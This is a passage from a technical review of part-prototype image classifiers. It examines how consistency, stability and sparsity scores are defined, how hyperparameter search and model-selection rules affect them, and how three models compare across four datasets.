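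The same paper's results for combined networks give indirect evidence about variation between seeds. A ProtoPNet that combines a VGG, a ResNet and a DenseNet has a consistency score of 23.9, the average of the scores for VGG-19 (31.6), ResNet-34 (15.1) and DenseNet-121 (24.9). The same calculation reproduces TesNet's combined score, so the combined scores appear to be plain averages over the member networks.

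Other combinations consist of networks that differ only in their seed, all with a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on iNaturalist. ProtoTree's consistency was 16.4 for one network, 17.2 for three and 16.8 for five. ProtoPool's was 34.6, 34.3 and 34.4. Stability changed by at most 1.4 points. Individual runs vary more than these averages do, but their standard deviation seems to be perhaps one or two points, far less than the effect of changing the backbone.

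The number of prototypes per class can affect consistency much more than the seed does. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) retrained the earlier models on DINO and DINOv2 backbones, which are vision transformers trained on unlabeled images. On the larger DINOv2 backbone, going from three to five prototypes per class raised TesNet's consistency from 36.3 to 58.6 and lowered its accuracy from 90.7% to 90.4%. Zhu and colleagues gave no spread either, but a 22-point difference is unlikely to come from the seed alone.

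ProtoPNet's consistency on these backbones was only 0.8 to 4.8, but its stability was 46 to 75. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues show, its strongest matches are mostly outside the bird. Boxes that contain no bird parts either before or after noise is added would explain the low consistency and high stability.

### How the definition changes the number

Carmichael and colleagues criticise the 72 × 72 box because its size does not depend on the backbone. In most of the backbones used for part-prototype models, every feature vector depends on the whole image, so a small box gives a false impression of what the model responded to. They still used this size when scoring PixPNet, because a common size makes the evaluation reproducible and comparable. But they used the receptive field, the pixels that can affect a feature vector, to place the box instead of the enlarged similarity map.

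They applied both placements to ten trained networks. Consistency was higher with the receptive-field placement for eight of them, the same for one and lower for one. For a VGG-16, it rose from 44.1 to 69.5 without retraining. Their main comparison compares this 69.5 with a score of 24.9 for ProtoPNet, which they took from Huang and colleagues. More than half of that gap disappears if PixPNet uses the older placement.

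The images also differ because PixPNet's were uncropped. If a bird fills half the width and half the height of a photograph, a 72-pixel box covers four times as much of the bird as it would after cropping. This makes the box more likely to contain the same part in every image.

In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) changed the scoring rule and applied both scores to FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with an exact outline for each of five parts. They argue that a fixed box around a point poorly represents the part's true extent, and that looking only at a prototype's top patches misrepresents how the model decides.

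| Measure | Where the prototype counts as active | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, Huang and colleagues | 72 × 72 box around the best match | Pass if one part reaches 80% coverage |
| Consistency, Schlinge and colleagues | Box around the 5% most relevant pixels, for the five most active prototypes per image | Average coverage over all parts, no threshold |
| Purity, PIP-Net | The ten best-matching patches | Share of patches that show the same part |
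| Consistency on FunnyBirds, Turbé and colleagues | Every location where the weighted match exceeds 0.1 | Same rule as Huang and colleagues, with exact part outlines |

The prototype from the five-image example passes Huang and colleagues' test. Under the average that Schlinge and colleagues use, taking coverage as the share of all five images, it would score (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2)/15, or about 0.11. A prototype that covered only the beak in every image would score 1/15, or about 0.07. The average gives higher scores to regions that cover many parts, so a perfectly reliable prototype can score lower than an erratic one. Purity can overrate an erratic prototype. If image 5 were the weakest match, a measure restricted to the four best matches would give the prototype from the example a perfect score.

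Stability scores also depend on how stability is defined. Huang and colleagues tried two alternative definitions with ResNet-34. One requires the boxes before and after the noise to overlap by at least 80%, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The other replaces random noise with an attack, which searches for a small image change that disrupts the similarity map. ProtoPNet's stability dropped from 53.8 to 35.1 with the overlap rule and to 26.2 with the attack. Their own model's stability dropped from 72.1 to 70.4 with the overlap rule and to 60.8 with the attack. The ranking of the six models hardly changed, although ProtoPool and Deformable ProtoPNet, which were 0.6 points apart, swapped places under the overlap rule.

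The safest comparisons are between models in the same table with the same backbone. In Huang and colleagues' table, ProtoPNet, Deformable ProtoPNet, TesNet and their own model can be compared this way, but ProtoTree and ProtoPool need more caution because their scores come from differently chosen images. PixPNet's two placements can be compared with each other, but neither can be compared directly with scores for cropped images. Purity, the average without a threshold and the FunnyBirds scores each have their own scale. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) uses "consistency" for the distance between prototypes from different runs.

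### Datasets with part annotations

Like purity, both scores require labelled parts, so Huang and colleagues reported only accuracy for Stanford Cars. Most other papers report the scores only for CUB-200-2011.

Huang and colleagues also tested three models on PartImageNet, which has 24,095 images of 158 classes, with labels for 41 kinds of part. Their own model had the highest consistency on all five backbones, followed by TesNet and then ProtoPNet, the same order as on birds. ProtoPNet's consistency was almost the same as on birds with the two ResNets, but about half as high with the other three backbones. With VGG-19, for example, it fell from 31.6 to 15.7. Their own model's consistency fell from 70.6 to 47.5 with ResNet-34.

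Stability was higher than on birds for all three models and all five backbones. With ResNet-34, ProtoPNet's stability rose from 53.8 to 70.3. The two datasets divide objects into parts differently, so the increase may be due more to the annotations than to how well the models handle noise. Consistency scores also can't be directly equated across datasets.

### Automatic scores and human judgement

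The main argument for the scores is that they don't require a user study. Huang and colleagues contrast them with HIVE, a method that asks people to judge explanations, which takes a great deal of human effort and gives subjective results. Once a dataset has part annotations, a computer can score any number of models on it, even during hyperparameter search.

A user study by Turbé and colleagues illustrates the effort saved. For each of 77 prototypes in their model ProtoFM, they drew 50 random images and counted how many belonged to the prototype's most common category. The average was 86%. This meant sorting 3,850 images for one trained model, and five seeds would require five times as many.

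The study also found prototypes for categories that bird annotations cannot capture. One marked people in 82% of its images, and another responded to text such as signatures. Both are useful for understanding what the model has learned, and the second suggests a possible bias in the dataset. Neither would count toward the consistency score, because neither corresponds to an annotated bird part.

A prototype can be highly consistent without marking a useful part. On FunnyBirds, PIP-Net scored a perfect 1.00 for both consistency and stability, but 0 on a test of whether its explanations pick out the parts that distinguish one class from another. ProtoViT, a model built on vision transformers, had a stability of 0.98 and a consistency of 0.00 but scored 0.92 on the same test.

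The scores also do not penalise repetition. A model whose ten prototypes for a species all mark the head can reach 100% consistency. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a distinctiveness score, which measures how little the regions of a class's prototypes overlap. With three prototypes per class on the larger DINOv2 backbone, Huang and colleagues' model scored 67.8 for consistency but only 25.7 for distinctiveness.

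### OPAL and the link with accuracy

Huang and colleagues found that among models with the same backbone, more accurate ones generally had higher consistency and stability, and that ProtoPNet's consistency rose during training. Two later ablations, experiments that remove parts of a model to see what they contribute, suggest that this link is not reliable enough for accuracy to serve as a rough check on explanations.

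Zhu and colleagues began with prototypes found by clustering the features of a frozen backbone, which gave an accuracy of 78.0% and a consistency of 63.7. Fine-tuning the backbone raised accuracy to 90.8% but lowered consistency to 55.6. Fine-tuning with an added loss to keep patches close to their prototypes raised consistency to 66.4, with an accuracy of 91.0%.

The other, more recent ablation is in *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a model that gives each class five fixed prototype channels and makes all channels compete for every location in the image. For each channel, only the strongest location counts. Removing both the competition and this selection lowered accuracy on birds only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

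Carretero and colleagues ran three seeds and reported a standard deviation of 0.2 points for accuracy, but none for consistency or stability. Drops of more than ten points are still much larger than the seed variation implied by Huang and colleagues' combined networks, though those were different models.

OPAL's ranking is less certain. Carretero and colleagues placed it second on both scores, behind LucidPPN on consistency (71.2) and PIP-Net on stability (89.7). Its lead over PIP-Net on consistency is only 0.7 points. If each of OPAL's 1,000 bird prototypes had an independent 50% chance of passing, the standard deviation of its score between runs would be 1.6 points.

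The comparison also mixes backbones. The scores for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool match Huang and colleagues' results for ResNet-152, while OPAL's accuracy matches its version with the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny. The table leaves out Huang and colleagues' own model, whose consistency of 62.1 with ResNet-152 would have moved OPAL down to third place. Carretero and colleagues warn against generalising too far from a single benchmark, since CUB-200-2011 was the only one of their five main datasets with part annotations.

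## ProtoPNeXt: what hyperparameter search does to accuracy and prototype quality

In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Moffett and colleagues tested whether newer part-prototype models are more accurate because of better designs or better tuning. They gave competing designs the same computing time to find good hyperparameters. Their framework, ProtoPNeXt, divides a part-prototype model into three interchangeable modules: the backbone with any added layers, the layer that compares prototypes with the image, and the layer that turns similarities into class scores.

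In a second experiment, the search target also included measures of prototype quality. The results show how much the properties of explanations can change with the hyperparameters while the model design stays the same.

### How the search works

Bayesian hyperparameter search uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. The software trains a model with one set of hyperparameters and measures its performance on validation images. It then updates a statistical model, which takes little compute, that predicts how untried settings will perform and how uncertain each prediction is. The next trial uses settings that are predicted to perform well or whose predictions are very uncertain. A random search would keep trying settings similar to ones that had already performed poorly.

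| Setting | Range or distribution |
|---|---|
| Prototypes per class | 1 to 16 |
| Added layers after the backbone | 0 to 2 |
| Length of the feature vectors, if there are added layers | 1/16 to 2 times the backbone's output |
| Weight of the cluster term | Normal, mean −0.8, standard deviation 0.5 |
| Weight of the separation term | Normal, mean 0.08, standard deviation 0.1 |
| Penalty on last-layer weights | 0.00001 to 0.001, on a log scale |
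| Learning-rate multiplier | Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.4 |
| Epochs between learning-rate steps | 2 to 10 |
| Epochs in each phase before the first projection | 3 to 15 |

The cluster weight is usually negative because the cluster term measures similarity here, which training should increase. A negative separation weight would pull prototypes towards patches of other classes, and 21% of draws from the listed distribution are negative, so the searches included some harmful settings.

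Willard and colleagues compared three designs: the original ProtoPNet with Euclidean distance, the same model with cosine similarity, and Deformable ProtoPNet with cosine similarity. For the deformable model, the search also covered the number of pieces per prototype, from one to nine. They used six backbones (two each from the DenseNet, ResNet and VGG families) and uncropped bird images. Each search had a budget of 12 computational days, or three calendar days with four models training in parallel. They held out 10% of the official training images, about 600, as a validation set to guide the search.

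One comparison in ProtoPNeXt covers 1,713 runs of the two cosine designs. If these runs came from the twelve accuracy-only searches, each search trained about 143 models, using about two GPU-hours per model.

A fixed time limit favours designs that train quickly. The searches with cosine similarity completed more runs than those with Euclidean distance, so they had more chances to find good settings. The results show what each design can achieve within the time limit, which may be less than it could with longer training.

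### Accuracy after equal tuning

Euclidean distance depends on the lengths of two vectors as well as their directions. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between them:

$$\cos(p_j, \tilde{z}) = \frac{p_j \cdot \tilde{z}}{\lVert p_j \rVert \, \lVert \tilde{z} \rVert}$$

For example, two vectors that point the same way but have lengths 1 and 3 have a cosine similarity of 1, the highest possible. Their squared distance is 4, so ProtoPNet's original formula gives them a similarity of only about 0.2.

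Models using cosine similarity were generally more accurate than those using Euclidean distance on all six backbones. The first settings tried with cosine similarity beat the best Euclidean model from the whole search. The original design with cosine similarity and a ResNet-50 reached 86.4% accuracy, equal to the published figure for Deformable ProtoPNet. Willard and colleagues conclude that gains credited to new methods in the literature may have come from the similarity measure and tuning.

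*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021), which introduced the deformable model, supports this conclusion. It includes results for a version whose prototype pieces could not move. With four pieces per prototype and a ResNet-50, both versions reached 86.4%, while a ProtoPNet retrained on the same uncropped images reached 81.1%. Movement therefore explains none of the 5.3-point lead on this backbone. Cosine similarity cannot be credited with the whole lead either, because the version with fixed pieces also differs from ProtoPNet in its loss function and in having several pieces per prototype.

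A later version of the study, *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (Moffett, Willard and colleagues, 2026), separates the effects of tuning and the similarity measure. It compares Euclidean distance with cosine similarity in five designs and finds cosine similarity more accurate in all of them. In its appendix, tuned ProtoPNets with a ResNet-50 reach 84.5% accuracy with Euclidean distance and 86.5% with cosine similarity. Of the gain over the earlier 81.1%, tuning and the changed training setup would account for about 3.4 points and cosine similarity for another 2.0.

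Moffett and colleagues also tried scaling all vectors to the same length before calculating the distance. This gave 85.8%, so most of the benefit of cosine similarity on this backbone seems to come from ignoring vector length. In an ablation with a ResNet-50, *Geodesic Prototype Matching via Diffusion Maps for Interpretable Fine-Grained Recognition* (2025) reports a similar gain from cosine similarity, from 80.3% to 81.7%. Moffett and colleagues found a much larger gain with DenseNet-161, where cosine similarity raised ProtoPNet's accuracy from 69.2% to 78.6%.

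The evidence is weaker for cars. With a ResNet-50, the tuned cosine ProtoPNet reached 77.9% accuracy, above the Euclidean version's 65.5% but below the 88.9% published for ProtoPool. On the other two backbones, it was at least 8 points below the best published results. Part of the gap may come from the data. The original Stanford Cars download is no longer available, so Moffett and colleagues used a public copy of uncertain origin with known labelling errors. New results on cars are therefore hard to compare with older ones, and it remains unclear whether tuning can replace newer designs on datasets other than birds.

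One accuracy table in the original preprint appears to have its DenseNet and VGG headings swapped, because its older results match those of Donnelly, Barnett and Chen only if the headings are switched. The ResNet-50 results agree across the tables.

### The prototype score

For the second experiment, Willard and colleagues averaged three measures into a prototype score: the consistency score, the stability score and a new measure called prototype sparsity. For $K$ classes, $P$ unique prototypes, a feature grid of $H \times W$ cells and prototypes that each cover $h \times w$ cells, prototype sparsity is

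$$v_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{K + K/(HW)}{P + P\,hw/(HW)}.$$

A rigid prototype covers one cell, so for rigid models the formula reduces to $K/P$. A bird model scores 0.10 with 2,000 prototypes and 0.50 with 400. Willard and colleagues give the measure's range as 0 to 1, but models that share prototypes between classes can score above 1. In the later version, a ProtoTree with 198 prototypes for 200 species scores 1.01. The measure is unrelated to the sparsity of the last layer, which counts weights close to zero.

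The joint search maximised accuracy multiplied by the prototype score. On ResNet-50 with rigid prototypes, it raised the prototype score from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 86.2%, or about twelve test images.

The gain may come mostly or entirely from using fewer prototypes. Prototype sparsity counts for a third of the prototype score, and going from ten prototypes per species to two would raise it from 0.1 to 0.5. This would add 13.3 points to the score even if consistency and stability stayed the same.

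The main results table gives only the combined score, but the preprint also shows a model with 253 prototypes and 86.2% accuracy, which is probably the winner of the joint search. Its prototype sparsity is 200/253, or 0.79, and its three measures average 0.814, so its consistency and stability must add up to about 1.65. The three measures for the model from the accuracy-only search add up to 2.03. If that model had more than about 530 prototypes, its consistency and stability added up to more than 1.65, and the joint search lowered their sum. The comparable cosine model in the later version had 829 prototypes.

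Willard and colleagues nevertheless describe their jointly tuned models as sparser, more consistent and more stable. Checking this for the ResNet-50 model would require individual scores.

The preprint also shows that many of the cosine models from both kinds of search have similar accuracy but very different prototype scores. In the later version, Moffett and colleagues found that prototype sparsity varied most among ProtoPNets of similar accuracy, while stability did not seem very sensitive to the hyperparameters. Consistency tended to rise with accuracy. Two research groups could therefore tune the same design to the same accuracy and report very different explanation sizes.

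The number of distinct prototypes can also fall during projection, when several prototypes of a class land on the same training patch and become duplicates. The number per class set before training is therefore only an upper limit. Moffett and colleagues found that, among the most accurate tenth of ProtoPNets with a ResNet-50 on birds, about 29% of the initial prototypes remained distinct with cosine similarity and 63% with Euclidean distance. A paper that reports the initial setting as the size of the explanation can overstate the number of different patches, by an amount that depends on the similarity measure.

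### Choosing the final model

A search produces many trained models, so researchers must choose which to report. The main results use the model with the highest validation accuracy, even after the joint search. The appendix to *This Looks Better than That* repeats the comparison with three other selection rules. The table lists test accuracy followed by the prototype score for ResNet-50. "Joint target" means accuracy multiplied by the prototype score.

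| Prototypes | Rule for choosing the model | Accuracy-only search | Joint search | Change in prototype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Validation accuracy | 86.4 / 67.6 | 86.2 / 81.4 | +13.8 |
| Rigid | Test accuracy | 87.0 / 61.1 | 87.0 / 72.3 | +11.2 |
| Rigid | Joint target on validation images | 82.2 / 80.9 | 83.8 / 85.9 | +5.0 |
| Rigid | Joint target on test images | 85.1 / 78.2 | 83.8 / 85.9 | +7.7 |
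| Deformable | Validation accuracy | 85.5 / 39.6 | 84.8 / 49.6 | +10.0 |
| Deformable | Test accuracy | 86.8 / 38.2 | 85.4 / 33.5 | −4.7 |
| Deformable | Joint target on validation images | 81.4 / 60.4 | 79.8 / 56.6 | −3.8 |
| Deformable | Joint target on test images | 81.4 / 60.4 | 79.4 / 62.2 | +1.8 |

For rigid prototypes, selecting the model by test accuracy instead of validation accuracy lowers the joint search's prototype score from 81.4 to 72.3, although accuracy changes by only 0.8 points. For deformable prototypes, the same change turns a gain of 10.0 points into a loss of 4.7. Training does not explain these differences, because the models come from the same searches.

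Some of the improvement credited to the joint search can be achieved without it. The accuracy-only search produced a rigid model with a prototype score of 80.9, but the usual selection rule excluded it because its accuracy was 82.2%. The joint search helped mainly by finding a model with a similar score and an accuracy of 86.2%.

The joint search raised the prototype score more consistently for rigid prototypes (all twelve comparisons) than for deformable ones (nine of twelve). Each set of twelve covers three backbones and four selection rules, but the comparisons are not independent because all four rules select models from the same searches. Willard and colleagues appear to have run each search once, so the results do not show how much the winning scores would vary across repeated searches.

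The later version shows that the selection rule can also change the size of an explanation. Among models of ST-ProtoPNet, another ProtoPNet variant, that used cosine similarity and a DenseNet-161 on photographs of 120 dog breeds, the one with the best validation accuracy had 311 prototypes and the one with the best test accuracy had 800. Both had a test accuracy of 84.1%. The difference was smaller for ProtoPNet with cosine similarity and a ResNet-50 on birds, where the two rules led to models with 829 and 861 prototypes.

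These searches also indicate roughly how much selecting on test images inflates accuracy. Across both cosine designs and all six backbones, the model with the best test accuracy scored 0.2 to 2.1 points higher than the one with the best validation accuracy, averaging 1.1. Some of this difference may be real, because good models are easier to identify with a larger sample, but some is luck. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) used the same tuning method and chose its skin-lesion model by validation accuracy.

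### The noise in 600 validation images

The small validation set helps to explain why the selection rule matters so much. If a model's true accuracy is 86.4%, the standard error of its accuracy on 600 images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.864 \times 0.136}{600}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 percentage points. On the roughly 5,800 test images, it is 0.45 points.

A comparison between two models is nearly as noisy. If exactly one of them is correct on 10% of images, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on the validation set and 0.4 on the test set. If one model is truly better by one point, the worse one has about a 22% chance of ranking higher on the validation set, compared with less than 1% on the test set. In a search with more than a hundred models, several are likely to be this close to the top, so both the choice between them and the selected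 model's prototype score are partly random.

The validation images may also have been slightly easier than the test images. Test accuracy was on average 1.3 points lower than validation accuracy for the cosine models with rigid prototypes, and 0.9 points lower for deformable prototypes. Willard and colleagues report this difference as highly significant (p < 0.001), but they treat 1,713 runs as independent. If the runs shared one validation set, as the description suggests, a different set of 600 images could have shifted many of the results together.

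The problem is worse for the consistency score, which looks at each species separately. A validation set of 600 images averages only three per species. If a part is visible in all three, a prototype must mark it every time to pass, because two out of three is below the threshold of 0.8. A prototype that marks the same part in 85% of images would pass with a probability of 61% on three images and 85% on thirty. One that does so in 70% of images would pass with a probability of 34% on three and 16% on thirty. The validation score therefore separates good prototypes from poor ones much less sharply than the test score.

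Cross-validation would use more images for selection but take several times as much compute. Retraining with the winning settings and a few new seeds would take less. If the prototype score stayed near 81.4, it would be attributable to the hyperparameters. A fall towards 70 would suggest that the search had selected a run that scored well by chance.

### Does a higher score mean a better explanation?

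A hyperparameter search can raise the metric it optimizes without making explanations easier to understand. The simplest way to raise the prototype score like this is to remove prototypes. A model with one prototype per species, always on the bird's head, could score 100, but it would have only one example part per class to compare with the image.

The model with 253 prototypes is close to this extreme. If every species has at least one prototype of its own, at least 147 of the 200 species have exactly one. A short explanation may suit a user who wants a quick check, but it does little to help someone learn which combination of features identifies a species. Prototype sparsity makes up a third of the score's weight, so the score favours models that suit the first kind of user.

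To address this kind of concern, Willard and colleagues took two prototypes from the best model tuned only for accuracy and two from the best jointly tuned model, and showed the five images most similar to each. The regions marked by the jointly tuned model are tighter and more consistent. They also published the ten closest matches for 15 of its prototypes and made the full set available. These examples suggest that the higher score can reflect a visible improvement, but they are weak evidence that the improvement is general, because the researchers judged the images themselves and the closest matches tend to show a prototype at its best.

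The ProtoPNeXt paper acknowledges that its results are limited by how well the metrics measure interpretability, and that the metrics leave out other desirable qualities. It uses equal weights because the values the search could achieve were not known in advance, and says that other tasks may need different weights. It also keeps the feature grid at 7 × 7. On uncropped photographs, one cell can cover much of a small bird, so a prototype may be less specific than its score suggests.

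In a later user study, Moffett and colleagues found that people perceived prototypes from cosine models as more similar than those from Euclidean models by a ratio of 3 to 2. This result supports the choice of cosine similarity, but the study did not test whether people understand a model better when its prototype score is higher. The searches produced many models with similar accuracy but different scores, so researchers could test this by showing users explanations from pairs of these models.

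## Three prototype models on four datasets with four-fold cross-validation

Schlinge and colleagues varied the dataset, whereas ProtoPNeXt mostly kept it the same and varied the hyperparameters. The three models, ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, shared one training setup and were trained on CUB-200-2011 (birds), Stanford Cars, NICO and AwA2, with four runs of each. Only ProtoPNet does not share prototypes between classes. The study also includes a pruned version of ProtoPNet.

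Schlinge and colleagues made the measurements with QuanProto, an open-source library they released with the study. It contains 22 measures of explanation quality, 13 of which they count as new, and their re-implementations of the three models.

### Why the setup differs from the original papers

Schlinge and colleagues set aside 30% of each dataset for testing, to avoid choosing and testing models on the same images. They split the other 70% into four folds with the same mix of classes. Each run trains on three folds, or 52.5% of the dataset, and uses the fourth for validation. For birds, this gives about 31 training images per species, compared with about 30 in the original split, so a lack of training images cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

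| Setting | Original papers | Common setup | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data split | Half for training, half for testing | 70/30, with four folds | Separate images for choosing and testing models |
| Backbone | Several | ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet | None |
| Feature grid | 7 × 7, or 28 × 28 for PIP-Net with ResNet-50 | 7 × 7 | Fairer comparison |
| Length of feature vectors | 128, 256 or 512 for ProtoPNet | 128 for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool | More stable training |
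| Augmentation | Geometric only for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool | Geometric and photometric (changes in colour and brightness) | Better results when images are altered |

These changes made the published learning rates and training schedules unsuitable, so Schlinge and colleagues chose new ones with 50 tuning trials per dataset. Every trial used 100 epochs of joint training, in which the backbone and prototypes are trained together. They kept the loss term weights suggested in the original papers.

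Schlinge and colleagues expected lower accuracy from this setup. They said they wanted to find out whether the interpretable properties described in the original papers persist when the models are trained under less than ideal conditions.

### Accuracy and the shortfall

The table shows mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over four runs.

| Model | Birds | Cars | NICO | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
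| ProtoPNet | 70.2 ± 1.3 | 82.6 ± 1.1 | 90.0 ± 1.3 | 43.9 ± 3.0 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1 ± 1.8 | 81.8 ± 0.6 | 90.2 ± 1.2 | 40.6 ± 8.5 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 ± 0.2 | 83.3 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.9 | 46.3 ± 6.5 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 ± 0.6 | 85.8 ± 0.3 | 91.4 ± 0.3 | 62.4 ± 2.7 |

PIP-Net had the highest mean on every dataset. ProtoPNet beat ProtoPool by 2.9 points on birds, and ProtoPool was slightly ahead on cars and AwA2. Only the difference on birds is larger than the spreads. In a July 2025 preprint, Schlinge and colleagues listed a spread of 0.00 for every PIP-Net value in this comparison. They corrected this in the published version.

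Accuracy on AwA2 looks low next to the F1 scores, which balance missed attributes against false ones and range from 92% to 94%. For accuracy, an image probably counts as correct only if all 49 attributes are right. AwA2 labels attributes by animal class, so a photograph of a zebra's head has the same labels as one of the whole animal. A model can therefore do well by recognising the animal instead of its visible attributes.

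The preprint concludes from its NICO results that prototype models are generally robust to changes of background. However, it does not report accuracy on test images with familiar backgrounds, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy falls when the background changes.

Schlinge and colleagues say ProtoPNet and ProtoPool scored 5–10% below the original papers on birds and cars, but comparing their results with the published accuracies gives a wider range. The published accuracies for ProtoPNet on birds come from Chen and colleagues, and the others come from Rymarczyk and colleagues.

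| Model and dataset | Common setup | Published accuracy | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 70.2 | 79.2 (ResNet-34), 78.0 (ResNet-152) | 9.0, 7.8 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 82.6 | 86.1 (ResNet-34) | 3.5 |
| ProtoPool, birds | 67.3 | 80.3 (ResNet-34), 81.5 (ResNet-152) | 13.0, 14.2 |
| ProtoPool, cars | 83.3 | 88.9 (ResNet-50) | 5.6 |

ProtoPool's best published single-model result on birds is 85.5%, 18.2 points higher than the new result, but the published model started from a backbone pretrained on iNaturalist.

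Schlinge and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to halving the length of the feature vectors from 256 to 128. But 128 was already one of the original options for ProtoPNet. According to the preprint, performance with 256 was unstable in the new setup, so the shorter vectors may have helped. Neither version of the study reports accuracy with 256. Halving the vectors also doesn't explain why ProtoPool lost more than twice as much accuracy on birds as on cars.

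Schlinge and colleagues give two further reasons for the gap. First, they weighted the classification loss to compensate for unequal class sizes, but not the cluster and separation losses. The original work had evened out the classes before training by saving augmented copies of images. Second, they note that using a separate test set usually lowers accuracy slightly. In the ProtoPNeXt searches, choosing models by test accuracy raised the result by about one point on average, so the separate test set accounts for only a small part of the gap.

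Shorter training is another possible cause. Carmichael and colleagues report that the original ProtoPNet training set had 30 saved copies of each image, so one original epoch covered about 30 times as many images as an epoch in the new setup. The 100 epochs in the tuning trials therefore amount to three to four original epochs. Retraining ProtoPNet for longer, with everything else fixed, would test this.

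For PIP-Net, Schlinge and colleagues report a shortfall of 8%, without naming the dataset, and attribute it mainly to the coarser grid. This is plausible, since a cell in a 7 × 7 grid covers 16 times the area of a cell in a 28 × 28 grid. They consider a common grid fairer because the original paper does not describe grid size as core to the design. But Nauta and colleagues had enlarged the grid to suit PIP-Net's training method. Using the common grid therefore removed something that only PIP-Net had relied on, which makes its lead in accuracy more impressive.

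### How many classes a prototype affects

The table shows sparsity, the percentage of last-layer weights that are near zero. The figure in brackets is the average number of classes or attributes for which a prototype has a non-zero weight, calculated from the published means. This average refers to slots for ProtoPool and to the prototypes still in use after training for PIP-Net.

| Model | Birds (200 classes) | Cars (196 classes) | NICO (10 classes) | AwA2 (49 attributes) |
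|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 99.3 ± 0.2 (1.4) | 99.4 ± 0.1 (1.3) | 60.3 ± 8.5 (4.0) | 18.3 ± 1.0 (40) |
| ProtoPool | 96.0 ± 0.6 (7.9) | 99.3 ± 0.1 (1.4) | 89.6 ± 0.7 (1.0) | 96.4 ± 1.3 (1.7) |
| PIP-Net | 99.3 ± 0.1 (3.3) | 99.5 ± 0.04 (3.8) | 98.9 ± 0.9 (1.1) | 98.7 ± 0.1 (6.4) |

ProtoPNet's explanations are much more complex on NICO and AwA2 than on birds. On birds, a typical prototype affects the score of one or two species, so a user can read it as evidence for those species. On AwA2, it affects 40 of the 49 attributes. A researcher who tested only on birds and cars, as most papers do, would have concluded that ProtoPNet reliably learns a sparse last layer.

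The penalty that pushes weights towards zero may explain part of the drop. A weight in a ten-class layer matters for a larger share of the training images than one in a 200-class layer, so a penalty of the same strength removes fewer weights. The task on AwA2 is also different. Attributes such as stripes and hooves occur together in the same animals, so a prototype that detects one helps predict the other.

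PIP-Net's sparsity is about 99% on every dataset, partly because the model starts with so many prototypes. Its last layer has columns for 2,048 prototypes, but on AwA2 it uses only 206 of them. Sparsity there would be about 90% even if each of those 206 had a weight for every attribute. The bracketed values vary much more than sparsity does, from 1.1 classes on NICO to 6.4 attributes on AwA2.

By contrast, ProtoPool's layer is densest on birds, where a slot affects about eight species, and almost perfectly sparse on NICO. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that cars share simple parts such as tyres, while bird species share more complex features.

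### Why the ranking by local size reverses

The next table gives the global size of each model, followed by its local size.

| Model | Birds | Cars | NICO | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 / 1,348 ± 147 | 1,960 / 1,198 ± 106 | 50 / 15.6 ± 3.8 | 490 / 184 ± 18 |
| ProtoPool | 205 / 168 ± 15 | 201 / 170 ± 51 | 50 / 3.4 ± 0.8 | 168 / 88 ± 21 |
| PIP-Net | 858 ± 77 / 67.7 ± 0.3 | 514 ± 18 / 69.0 ± 0.3 | 214 ± 137 / 70.8 ± 0.7 | 206 ± 10 / 70.4 ± 0.3 |

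PIP-Net has by far the smallest local size on birds and the largest on NICO. This reversal was almost inevitable given how many prototypes Schlinge and colleagues assigned to each model. On NICO, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool had only 50 prototypes each, so their local size could not exceed 50, while PIP-Net started with 2,048 on every dataset.

PIP-Net's local size hardly changes, although its global size on AwA2 is a quarter of its size on birds. The preprint suggests that local size depends mostly on the initial number of prototypes. The 49-cell grid may also matter. The prototype scores in each cell add up to 1, so at most 49 prototypes can score above 0.5 anywhere in the image. A local size of about 70 would fit a model in which most cells have one dominant prototype and a few are divided between several.

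The count includes prototypes with no weight for any class, so PIP-Net's explanation on NICO could use fewer than 71 prototypes. Counting only prototypes with a non-zero weight would show whether the reversal holds in the explanations users see.

### Does pruning reduce negative weights?

Chen and colleagues reported that prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several classes usually show background, and that ProtoPNet can remove them automatically. Schlinge and colleagues applied this pruning and state that it improved the ratio of negative to positive weights, but their results support this only for birds.

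| Dataset | Prototypes removed | Ratio before pruning | Ratio after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 108 of 2,000 | 0.25 ± 0.19 | 0.19 ± 0.13 |
| Cars | 175 of 1,960 | 0.10 ± 0.04 | 0.15 ± 0.05 |
| NICO | 0 of 50 | 0.46 ± 0.12 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |
| AwA2 | 22 of 490 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 1.05 ± 0.13 |

The drop on birds is much smaller than the spread between runs and does not seem to come from fewer negative weights. The mean sparsity and ratio imply that pruning changed the number of negative weights from roughly 560 to 540, while positive weights increased from about 2,240 to 2,860.

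On NICO, pruning removed no prototypes in any of the four runs, so this dataset serves as an accidental control. The ratio still rose by 0.05 and sparsity fell from 60.3% to 55.1%, probably because of further training of the last layer after the pruning step. Since this training alone can apparently change the ratio by 0.05, changes of 0.05 or 0.06 on cars and birds are weak evidence that pruning affects the ratio.

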